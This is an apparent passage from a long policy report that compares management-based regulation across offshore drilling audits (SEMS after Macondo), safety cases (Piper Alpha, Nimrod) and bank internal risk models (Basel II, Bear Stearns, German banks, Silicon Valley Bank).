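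The agency can cite or fine a company that breaks the rule, and can bar it from operating offshore if the problems are serious and pervasive. If a scheduled audit finds faults and the operator sends the agency a timetable for correcting them, the agency considers this when deciding whether to issue a citation. This reduces firms' incentive to hide what they find, a problem Coglianese and Lazer identified.

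BOEMRE estimated that a highly active operator would spend about $1.67 million a year to maintain its system, including $300,000 on hazard analysis. Macondo was costing BP roughly $1 million a day, so stopping work for a few days because of a strange test result would cost more than running the system for a year. An operator that could easily afford the system might still resist stopping work.

Under the 2010 rule, a company's own qualified staff could carry out the audits. The second rule, SEMS II, ended this. The Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) set a deadline of June 2015 for operators to use independent auditors accredited by a body BSEE had approved. The rule also gave everyone on a facility the authority and responsibility to stop work that created an imminent danger. Operators had to make clear who had the final say over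 safety at any given time, which had been unclear at Macondo. They also had to let workers report violations directly to BSEE.

BSEE chose outside auditors against the advice of a National Academies committee. In its 2012 report, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems*, the committee had preferred trained company auditors who were independent of the facility they examined, because it thought managers would be more likely to act on findings they regarded as their own. It also insisted that government inspectors would still need a continuing presence offshore. The 2023 committee saw advantages in both kinds of auditor but noted that BSEE had not yet built its own team of accredited auditors.

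### What the audits found

BSEE enforced the requirement to have an audit. When the first deadline passed in November 2013, it cited 12 operators and ordered five of them to stop operating, according to Offshore Engineer's *BSEE cites 12 for SEMS non-compliance*. But the audits varied in quality. The first reports ranged from a blank spreadsheet to a comprehensive narrative, an official said at the conference covered in the Oil & Gas Journal's *OTC*. Some operators feared that BSEE would treat any fault an auditor found as proof of a deficient system, according to BSEE's *SEMS Program Summary* (2014).

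Later audits were more consistent. BSEE (2024) compared three rounds of these audits and classified the deficiencies as failures to design, carry out, or maintain part of the operator's system.

| Audit round | Reports | Deficiencies per audit | Design | Carrying out | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | 60 | 9.4 | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| 2017–2020 | 52 | 9.2 | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| 2020–2023 | 50 | 7.8 | 27% | 44% | 30% |

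Companies wrote the missing procedures, and auditors shifted their attention to whether workers followed them. The overall fall in deficiencies came entirely from 12 of the system's 17 elements, where the average dropped from 4.8 per audit to 2.9. The average rose from 4.7 to 4.9 in the other five, which are safe work practices and the same four elements that MMS had identified in 2009 as the source of most accidents. BSEE described this as "stalled progress".

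The numbers are rough. More thorough auditors will find more faults, so a steady count could hide some improvement. BSEE's figures also conflict. Its analysis gives an overall average of 7.8 deficiencies per report, but elsewhere it gives averages of 9.5 for deepwater operators and 11.5 for the rest, and the overall average cannot be lower than both. The finding that the same elements remain weakest is more reliable because it recurs in every round.

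Operators often corrected problems without addressing their causes. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis* reported in 2020 that only 5% to 20% of corrective actions in the 2017–2020 round dealt with underlying causes, depending on the element. In the next round, one operator responded to incomplete incident reports by emailing the investigators a reminder, much as Boeing had sent alerts about a procedure that workers found too confusing to follow. Another removed lifting slings with unreadable labels but did not address what had allowed them onto the platform.

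The audits also largely missed drilling rigs, the kind of facility that exploded in 2010. By early 2023, auditors had visited an estimated 88% of the staffed platforms in the deepest Gulf waters. But of the 48 drilling rigs and similar vessels then working in US waters, 24 had never had a SEMS audit, and only 13 had had one in the latest round. Rigs work on short contracts, so an operator can argue that a newly hired rig has too few records to audit, or that one about to leave is not worth auditing. BSEE doubted that the regulations allowed it to insist on an audit in such cases.

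The rule requires auditors to visit only 15% of an operator's facilities in each round. If they visited no more than that and chose at random, a facility that stayed in place for all four rounds would have a 52% chance (0.85⁴) of never being visited.

BSEE partly blamed its own regulation. Operators had generally produced the required documents and largely followed their own practices, but the rule emphasised documentation over combining the elements into a single way of managing risk. Its hazard analysis requirements focused on occasional reviews of a whole facility and analyses of individual tasks. The danger at Macondo arose between these two levels, from a sequence of steps that engineers kept changing, and an operator could satisfy both requirements and still miss such a danger.

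This problem is milder than compliance only on paper, because the audits show that many companies do use their systems. It resembles the fading effect that the National Academies, citing Bennear, had noted in other management-based rules.

### Fewer injuries, unknown risk of a blowout

BSEE reports that injury and incident rates have generally fallen since 2010, although its 2024 analysis found that the improvement had levelled off and occasionally reversed. Even a steady fall would not show that SEMS had reduced the risk of another blowout like Macondo, because the Deepwater Horizon's crew had been congratulated on their injury record before that one.

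Other changes affected the figures. Companies removed more than 1,800 old shallow-water platforms in about 11 years, which reduced minor spills and injuries independently of safety policy. In 2016 BSEE added prescriptive rules on well design and blowout preventers, so any reduction in blowouts would be hard to credit to SEMS alone. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the reforms should be reducing overall risk, but that the incident data were insufficient to show a trend.

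Reports of near misses could eventually provide better evidence. By mid-2022, companies responsible for 92% of offshore production were contributing data to SafeOCS, a confidential programme that BSEE funds. But these were a small share of the companies working offshore, and workers seldom reported to SafeOCS directly. The comparable system for US aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and gives people who report their own mistakes legal protection that offshore workers lack.

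The 2023 committee also found that companies' commitment to SEMS remained uneven, and that they had done little together to improve the industry's safety culture. Congress had increased BSEE's funding enough to nearly double the number of inspectors in the Gulf, but they still focused on equipment, although most major accidents had organisational causes.

### The regulator merges again

In December 2019 the API published a new edition of RP 75 that tries to integrate the separate elements, and BSEE concluded that its audit findings supported adopting it. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed a proposed rule, SEMS III, that would adopt the new edition, revise the audit requirements and cover the cybersecurity of offshore control systems. The agency does not appear to have published the proposal since. If it has not, auditors are still checking companies against an edition from 2004. The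 same agenda includes a plan to make future offshore rules, which could include SEMS III, expire after five years unless the department renews them.

BSEE has continued to revise its prescriptive rules. In February 2026 it proposed narrow changes to the well control rule (BSEE, *Revisions to the 2023 Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule*). In June it updated nine technical standards, on subjects such as offshore structures and bolts (BSEE, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, 2026). In August the Interior Department moved to ease safety requirements for Arctic drilling, the Trump administration's second attempt to do so (Anchondo, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, 2026).

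The largest change came on July 10, 2026, when the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged BSEE with the leasing bureau. The order leaves the SEMS rules in force and keeps revenue collection in a separate office, so it does not fully recreate MMS. The department argues in the order that the root causes of Deepwater Horizon were mainly companies' operational failures, not deficiencies in how MMS was organised, and that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management and support staff.

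Opponents think the merger will weaken oversight. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, cites the National Commission's finding that putting leasing and safety regulation in the same agency created a dangerous conflict of interest. Two days before the order, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to investigate, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

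The National Academies found that the regulatory regime was ineffective and that its key staff had too little training for the risks of deepwater drilling. The department leaves this finding out of its argument, though it is right that companies made the fatal decisions at Macondo. The effect of a merger on these problems depends more on staff than on organisational structure. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that both bureaus had already lost scores of employees, and that the administration planned further funding cuts while expanding the new agency's responsibilities.

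Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that the merged agency's acting director was due to leave at the start of September 2026 for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well. The order directs the agency's head to expand and modernise offshore safety inspections, and to report on the measures taken by July 2027.

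## Safety cases: written arguments that an operation is safe

The American SEMS rules require an offshore operator to have a system for managing its risks, and one system can cover all its platforms. In the British North Sea, an operator must also write a safety case for each installation, giving the argument and evidence that the installation is acceptably safe. The regulator can accept or reject the safety case.

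An operator could run its management system conscientiously and still be unable to argue that its platform is safe, for example because the living quarters are too close to the gas equipment. But the safety case also depends on the management system, because much of the evidence that a platform will stay safe is proof that people carry out the inspections, training and repairs.

### The parts of a safety case

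The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for the operators of British military aircraft, takes its description of a safety case's parts largely from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. A claim is a statement about safety, such as "the aircraft is being operated safely". Evidence is what people learn by testing, analysing or observing the system. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and without it, the reader has documents whose relevance is unclear.

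The context section of a safety case defines the system, what it will do and where it will operate. No aircraft is safe for every purpose, so if crews start refuelling in mid-air or flying with night-vision equipment, the operator has to check whether the original safety argument still holds.

A broad claim is hard to prove directly, so the writers break it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. In the manual's example, one sub-claim is that the aircrew are competent to do a defined task.

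| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They are qualified | They passed an approved course with competent instructors | Course approvals, instructors' certificates, training records |
| They are in practice | Before every flight, someone compares their recent flying with a set minimum | Orders that set the minimum, monthly logbook checks, records showing that enough aircraft were available |
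| Someone reassesses them periodically | Orders require regular assessments, and these take place | The orders, and proof of the assessments |

Pilots' logbooks support the second sub-claim, but they could be out of date, so the case also needs evidence that supervisors check them.

The conclusion of a long argument can be much less certain than any of its parts. If a claim depends on 100 sub-claims, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A reviewer who only checks that every sub-claim has a document attached will learn little about whether the system is safe.

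### Piper Alpha and the North Sea regimes

Britain already had safety cases for nuclear sites, under a 1965 licensing law, but it regulated offshore platforms mainly through prescriptive rules. On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha production platform off Scotland and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the people directly affected by a failure have to organise safety themselves. He wanted operators to use the safety case to satisfy themselves that their activities were safe, and to keep discussing it with the regulator. His recommendations led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992.

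One argument for the change is that firms know their own risks best. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, agrees, and wants developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evidence. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes a regulation on firefighting water that seemed sensible but proved counterproductive, because the limited supply would have done more good if concentrated where it mattered. An operator writing a safety case can decide where to concentrate the water on its own platform, and can also change the platform's design if it starts at the design stage.

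Norway gave up its prescriptive approach after several serious accidents over 11 years, including a blowout on the Bravo platform in 1977 and the 1980 capsizing of the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating hotel for oil workers, which killed 123 of the 212 people on board. According to the National Academies' *Regulatory Reform* (2012), Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority kept a few explicit rules but relied mainly on industry standards for matters such as cementing and well integrity. The regulator and the companies revised these standards often. A drilling contractor needed an "acknowledgment of compliance" that covered its equipment, staff and management system.

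The main difference is that the British regulator decides whether the safety argument for an installation is good enough, while the Norwegian one looked more directly at whether the company was competent and followed good practice. The Norwegian regulator's staff made drop-in audits with outside experts. An operator could not drill without the regulator's consent, which it withheld if it thought the company lacked the expertise for its plan.

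The British and Norwegian systems may be hard to copy. The National Academies note that each country fitted its system to its own government, industry and workforce, and that Norway's depends on high trust between companies and the regulator. Norway also put its regulator under the labour ministry instead of the petroleum ministry. The legal scholar Rena Steinzor has criticised safety cases for relying on the surrounding regulatory culture, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

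Zotov claims that major accidents have stopped recurring in the North Sea since safety cases were introduced. This is weaker evidence for safety cases than it seems, because major accidents also stopped elsewhere. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) lists no major offshore disaster anywhere between 1989 and 2009, when the United States required neither safety cases nor management systems. The lull ended with a blowout off Australia, which also uses safety cases.

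### The fourfold gap in deaths

Deaths of individual workers are more common than disasters, so they allow a more direct comparison. The National Commission on Deepwater Horizon found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in US waters as in European waters. *Offshore Safety in the Wake of the Macondo Disaster* (Weaver, 2014) recounts that the commission thought different regulatory systems were the most likely explanation. Many of the same companies worked in both places, so the companies themselves are less likely to explain the gap.

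The size of the gap is uncertain because companies apparently reported their working hours in US waters inconsistently or incompletely before 2010, according to the National Academies. Missing hours make a death rate look too high. If the commission's figures included only half the true American hours, the real gap would be about twofold. Poor reporting probably does not explain the whole fourfold gap, because three-quarters of the hours would have to be missing to eliminate it.

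The number of deaths is also small and varies widely from year to year. US waters averaged one death a year from 2014 to 2018, then had six in 2019 and six in 2020 (two of them unrelated to work). The SEMS rules were in force throughout. Averaging over six years smooths out some of this variation, but one bad accident can still change the average.

Even if the gap was real and large, safety cases may not have caused it. The European figure combines countries with different regimes, including Norway. The American regulator was also much weaker at enforcing its rules. Weaver reports an inspector general's finding that only 50 of the 2,298 citations the regulator issued in 2009 (about 2%) had a documented follow-up inspection. Better enforcement of the old prescriptive rules might have saved some of the same lives. The age of the platforms, the kind of work and the strength of the unions could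 matter too.

The comparison is also poor evidence that safety cases prevent disasters like the Piper Alpha explosion. It covers six years that ended before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, so it mostly reflects accidents to individual workers. It is reasonable evidence that US waters were more dangerous for workers.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no fire suppression system. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and the flaws in the design were decades old.

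The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he severely criticised the aircraft's safety case. Military regulations had required one since 2002, whereas BP's system before Macondo was voluntary. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The work took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

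Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. But the RAF had been flying the ageing aircraft harder since the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so its good record under earlier conditions was weak evidence about the current risk.

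Some of the errors that the Military Aviation Authority describes would have been obvious to people who flew or maintained the aircraft. BAE wrote that the area where the fire later started had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither. BAE also wrote that crews used the hot-air pipe only when starting the engines, but they routinely used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning.

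BAE also underestimated fuel leaks. It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, but in 1988 the fleet was having about 30 such leaks a year. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. The estimate may have been for a single coupling, which would make the discrepancy smaller, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls it far too optimistic.

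In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that very few of the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base knew the safety case existed. BAE had left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230.

The defence technology company QinetiQ was supposed to catch such gaps as an independent adviser. But according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the review found that QinetiQ's manager for the project had signed off BAE's reports, or approved their signing off, without reading them. The ministry both operated and regulated the aircraft, so no outside body had to be convinced that it was safe.

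Haddon-Cave found that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). He recommended that the military keep safety cases but make them short, write them in-house with help from crews and maintainers, and rename them "Risk Cases". The new name was meant to remind people that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

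He pointed out that the problems were neither new nor limited to the military. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Witnesses told Cullen that outside consultants wrote cases that employees could not use, and that auditors followed paper trails but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority as a separate regulator. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, counts this among the review's most significant results. Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator own the safety case for each type of aircraft, but under the current manual, the case for a military aircraft in service belongs to the commander responsible for operating it. This seems better, because a regulator that owned the case would be judging its own argument.

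### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she notes that certification usually means deciding whether a product reduces risk to an acceptable level, but that regulators differ in how they decide and what evidence they require. She objects mainly that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached.

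An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think it is, and may stop after finding enough. According to Andrew Rae's summary in a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Leveson also thinks the regulator may adopt the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence, when it should act as their adversary. A post in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another thread on the same list, restated her claim as the testable hypothesis that regulators are more likely to accept a dangerous system by mistake when they judge an argument than when they check off specific precautions.

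The computer scientist Peter Ladkin doubted that this bias was peculiar to safety cases. Replying to Rae in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who certify airliner designs on the FAA's behalf did not suffer badly from it too. The 737 MAX has since made them a poor example of unbiased engineers, because Boeing kept its assumption about how pilots would react despite a simulator test that contradicted it. But the episode strengthens Ladkin's broader point, since nobody had asked Boeing for a safety case. Any firm that assesses its own product risks looking mainly for evidence that the product is safe.

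Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some of the criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write them at the end of development. But they consider the danger of confirmation bias credible, and think nobody has established how effective safety cases are. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research indicating that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. If so, people other than the writers have to do most of the correcting.

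One remedy is to have someone independent challenge the safety case. The Military Aviation Authority compares the writer of a safety case to a defence lawyer, whose argument has to survive cross-examination. Kelly warns that challenging a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that organisations often lack them. The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser, so independence does little good unless the adviser also reads the case, understands the aircraft and is willing to delay the project.

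Another way to counter the bias is to search for evidence against the safety case. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should point out where more work is necessary. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and suggest that hospitals might do better to use them to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that the hospitals are acceptably safe. Changing the wording will not cure the bias, but a reviewer can ask which of the operator's own records contradict the case, as the leak records did for the Nimrod.

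The third remedy is a regulator that can reject a safety case. The threat of rejection gives the operator a reason to find the weak points first, but the power is hard to use once a platform or aircraft exists. Kelly describes the "apologetic safety case", in which developers discover a problem too late to afford a redesign and make the best excuse the evidence allows. A regulator that first sees the argument at that stage must either accept the excuse or write off an expensive machine. It has better options if the operator must present its case while the design can still change.

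## Banks' own risk models as the basis of regulation

The operator of a British offshore platform must persuade the regulator that the platform is safe. A large bank can instead ask its supervisor to approve a statistical model of the bank's own risks. Once the supervisor approves this internal model, its results help determine how much capital the bank must have.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, not from depositors or other lenders. A bank with $100 million of loans and $8 million of capital can lose $8 million before its lenders lose anything. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. Deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue make lenders less likely to object, so regulators require a minimum amount of capital.

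### From fixed weights to internal models

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from major economies, agreed on an international minimum for bank capital, known as Basel I. Each type of asset had a fixed risk weight between 0% and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results and needed capital equal to at least 8% of the total.

An ordinary company loan had a risk weight of 100%, whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy. Loans to riskier borrowers earned more interest but required no extra capital, so banks had a reason to prefer them. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares these weights to a flat tax. Regulation based on banks' own risk models works more like a tax on pollution, with a higher charge for riskier assets.

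The Committee set out this alternative in a January 2001 consultation paper, *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach*, and made it part of Basel II in 2004. It relied on the familiar argument that firms know their own risks best, but it also wanted banks to manage risk better. One stated aim of Basel II was to give banks "incentives to adopt the more advanced risk-sensitive approaches", and the average requirement was slightly lower for banks that used models. Only the largest banks could afford the data and staff that the models required.

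### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

The bank first groups its borrowers by risk and estimates each group's probability of default (PD), the share of borrowers likely to default within a year. In the simpler version, regulators supply the other main inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much a borrower will owe at default and the share of that amount it will lose, called the loss given default (LGD).

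Multiplying these figures gives the expected loss. If a bank has lent $100 million, 1% of its borrowers default each year, and it loses 45% of each defaulted loan, its expected loss is $450,000 a year. Banks normally cover this from interest and provisions. They need capital for the years when losses are much higher.

The bank does not choose how to convert its estimates into capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives a formula that every bank must use. Without its adjustment for the length of the loan, it is

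*K* = LGD × [*N*((*G*(PD) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − PD].

Here *K* is the capital required for each dollar lent, *N* is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is its inverse. *R* measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The term that begins with *N* is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 should be worse. Subtracting PD removes the expected loss. Multiplying *K* by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, gives the loan's risk weight.

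For a typical company loan, with a 45% loss given default and two and a half years to run, an estimated default probability of about 1.3% gives a risk weight of 100%, and an estimate of about 0.17% gives a weight of 40%. On a $100 million loan, the bank must hold $8 million of capital under the first estimate and $3.2 million under the second. A bank that made only such loans could lend 12.5 times its capital under the first estimate and about 31 times under the second. At 31 times, losing 3.2% of the amount lent would leave it with no capital.

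A change of just over one percentage point in the bank's estimate therefore cuts its required capital by 60%. The formula is most sensitive at low probabilities of default, where supervisors have the least evidence for checking the estimate because defaults are rare.

The supervisor approves the model rather than each result it produces. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for managing risk. It then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults. These duties are the management-based part of the rules. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

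Checking even one bank's risk model is difficult. Suppose a model gives each of 500 borrowers a 0.2% chance of defaulting in a year, which implies one expected default a year. If the true probability is twice as high, the expected number is two. A supervisor might challenge the model only if there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing at least that many defaults were the model correct. That would require at least four defaults in a year, which would happen in only about 14% of years at the true default rate, if defaults are independent. More borrowers and more years of data help, but nobody has enough data to check directly what happens in the worst year out of 1,000.

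### Value at risk

Banks have been able to use their own models for trading risks since the 1990s. The usual measure was value at risk, the loss a bank should exceed only with a small, stated probability. If a bank's 99% one-day value at risk is $100 million, then according to its model, it has a 1% chance of losing more than that on any given day. With about 250 trading days a year, the bank should expect a larger loss on two or three of them.

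Value at risk does not measure how far losses exceed it on the worst days. One bank might lose $110 million on each of those days and another $2 billion, yet both would have the same value at risk. A trader can also take a large risk without raising the figure. A bet with a 0.5% chance each day of losing $1 billion, and a small profit otherwise, has no 99% value at risk on its own, because the chance of a loss is below 1%.

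A supervisor can count how often losses exceed the figure, but a year of data is weak evidence here too. If losses exceeded it on 2% of days instead of 1%, a year would still have about a 44% chance of containing four or fewer such days, which would not be unusual for an accurate model. Basel's newer trading rules replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. This would distinguish the two banks if their models estimated those rare losses correctly.

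### The SEC's programme for investment banks

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary programme for large investment banks. A firm that joined let the SEC supervise the whole group, including parts it did not otherwise regulate. In return, the firm's broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that traded securities, could use mathematical models to calculate their capital. Firms also had reason to join because the European Union threatened to restrict American groups that had no group-wide supervisor.

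The SEC directly supervised five firms under the programme: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Bear Stearns nearly went bankrupt in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan Chase with financial support from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In September, Lehman filed for bankruptcy, Merrill agreed to a takeover, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley came under Federal Reserve supervision.

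Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements even in the week it collapsed, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The programme required capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets, but the firm's total assets were about 33 times its capital, which means capital was only about 3% of total assets. Both ratios are possible if the average risk weight was around 30% or less, although capital is defined somewhat differently in the two ratios.

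The programme set no limit on leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets or debt to its capital. An older rule limited broker-dealers' debt to 15 times a narrower measure of capital, but it did not apply to whole groups, and broker-dealers could choose a different capital test instead. The older rule therefore does not support the conclusion that the SEC allowed leverage to double by removing a 15 to 1 limit.

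The liquidity requirement also assumed that a firm unable to borrow without collateral for a year could still borrow against good collateral. In March 2008 lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even against good collateral. Bear Stearns had understood this risk better than its regulator. It had been preparing for something like this since November 2006, with a 60-day cash analysis that the SEC Office of Inspector General considered more realistic than the SEC's test, but it still failed.

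SEC staff had noticed other warning signs. Before Bear Stearns joined the programme, they knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and exceeded its internal limits, but they did not try to make the firm reduce them. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff and at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. The managers sat with the traders whose risks they were supposed to check, and apparently never finished reviewing the firm's mortgage models before it collapsed.

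Bear Stearns also used value at risk more to report to the regulator than to manage its own risks. The figures it reported came from the risk managers' models, but the traders used different models. This is close to paper compliance. A supervisor who approved the official model would have learned little about how the firm decided what to buy.

The SEC approved four of the five firms before it finished inspecting them. It also let the firms' internal auditors do critical work on risk controls that its rule assigned to outside auditors. Before the collapse, the programme had about 25 staff.

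The SEC Office of Inspector General did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said the firm had enough capital and blamed a sudden loss of confidence. The inspector general thought that low capital might have made lenders unwilling to lend. SEC staff said the whole banking industry had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall, which suggests that a more diligent supervisor might also have missed it.

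Cox ended the programme in September 2008, saying that ["voluntary regulation does not work"](American Banker).

The SEC's announcement that it was ending the programme, covered in American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*, explains only part of the failure. Bear Stearns had joined the programme and met its requirements, so the requirements were too weak. The SEC's staff also acted as if they had no power to make the firm raise more capital while its capital ratio stayed above 10%.

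### German banks under two sets of rules

The SEC's programme was small, voluntary and poorly staffed. Germany's version of Basel II was a better test because its rules were binding on banks that chose to use models, and supervisors examined each model before approving it. Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's loan records to check whether the banks' estimates were accurate.

Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted internal models, and those banks made about half of the loans. Each bank moved its loan portfolios to the new rules one at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others whose requirement used fixed weights. It estimated default probabilities for both groups, but a low estimate reduced the capital requirement only for the first.

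The study compared different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Each bank was estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so the estimates should have been similar. But where a bank had already moved its loan to the new rules, and the estimate therefore affected its capital requirement, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower on average. For a typical loan, that reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

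The overall figures for 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern.

| | Loans under internal models | Loans still under fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |

The gap was widest for the loans with the lowest estimates, where banks expected 0.06% of borrowers to default and 0.53% did. Capital for these loans was 1.9% of unsecured lending, but the actual default rate would have required 6.1%. Across all the model-based loans, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

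Random error could explain some of the gap among the safest-looking loans, because a group chosen for its low estimates will include many that are low by mistake. But random error should also make the highest estimates too high, and defaults exceeded the estimates in all four risk groups. The recession does not explain the result either, since the models underestimated defaults every year, including during the recovery.

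Behn and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements. Banks with less capital had more to gain, and they gave lower risk estimates for the same company. Banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their estimates implied. But the researchers had interest rates for only a small part of the sample, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud.

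Banks may also have underestimated risk unintentionally. The bank with the most optimistic view of a company tends to offer it the best terms and win its business, so the loans a bank makes will include many whose risk its model has underestimated. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when those loans moved to the new rules, and the largest errors were in new loans. This pattern fits unintentional error, but it also fits deliberate underestimation by banks that left old estimates alone because a sudden cut would have been easy to notice.

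Whichever explanation is right, the supervisors did not correct the problem. They assessed hundreds of models one at a time, so they had less data for each assessment than the researchers had, and they could not see the interest rates on individual loans. The German evidence is more troubling for management-based regulation than the Macondo blowout because the rules were compulsory for these banks and a regulator was checking, but the banks still had a large financial incentive to produce low estimates.

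More recent evidence is less alarming. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, tested banks' models across the EU. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, default estimates were badly calibrated for between 3% and 16.7% of lending to small and medium-sized companies, depending on the test, and the share was falling. Correcting the errors would lower banks' main capital ratio by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

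The two results are not directly comparable because the newer one covers different countries and borrowers, and a statistical test will miss errors too small to distinguish from chance. But supervision had also become stricter. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations. The EBA (2026) also compares estimates between banks and against actual default rates, which makes an unusually optimistic model easier to spot.

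### Silicon Valley Bank

A supervisor can also find the right problems and fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had invested much of its customers' deposits in long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose, depositors rushed to withdraw, and regulators closed the bank on March 10, 2023.

The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank and blamed the bank's directors and managers first, for failing to manage their risks. It also found that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

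Silicon Valley Bank used its own models to manage interest-rate risk but not to set its capital requirement, so its failure is not evidence against Basel II's use of internal models for that purpose. The review also found that when these models showed too much risk, the bank changed their assumptions instead of dealing with the risk. A supervisor who saw only the new results would have thought the risk had fallen.

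The bank also faced lower capital and liquidity requirements after regulators relaxed the rules for banks of its size. Higher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to the review, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, also blamed a shift in policy that had discouraged forceful supervision. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the banking commentator bankregblog, describes this as the review's most interesting conclusion but also its most nebulous.

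### Simple limits behind complex models

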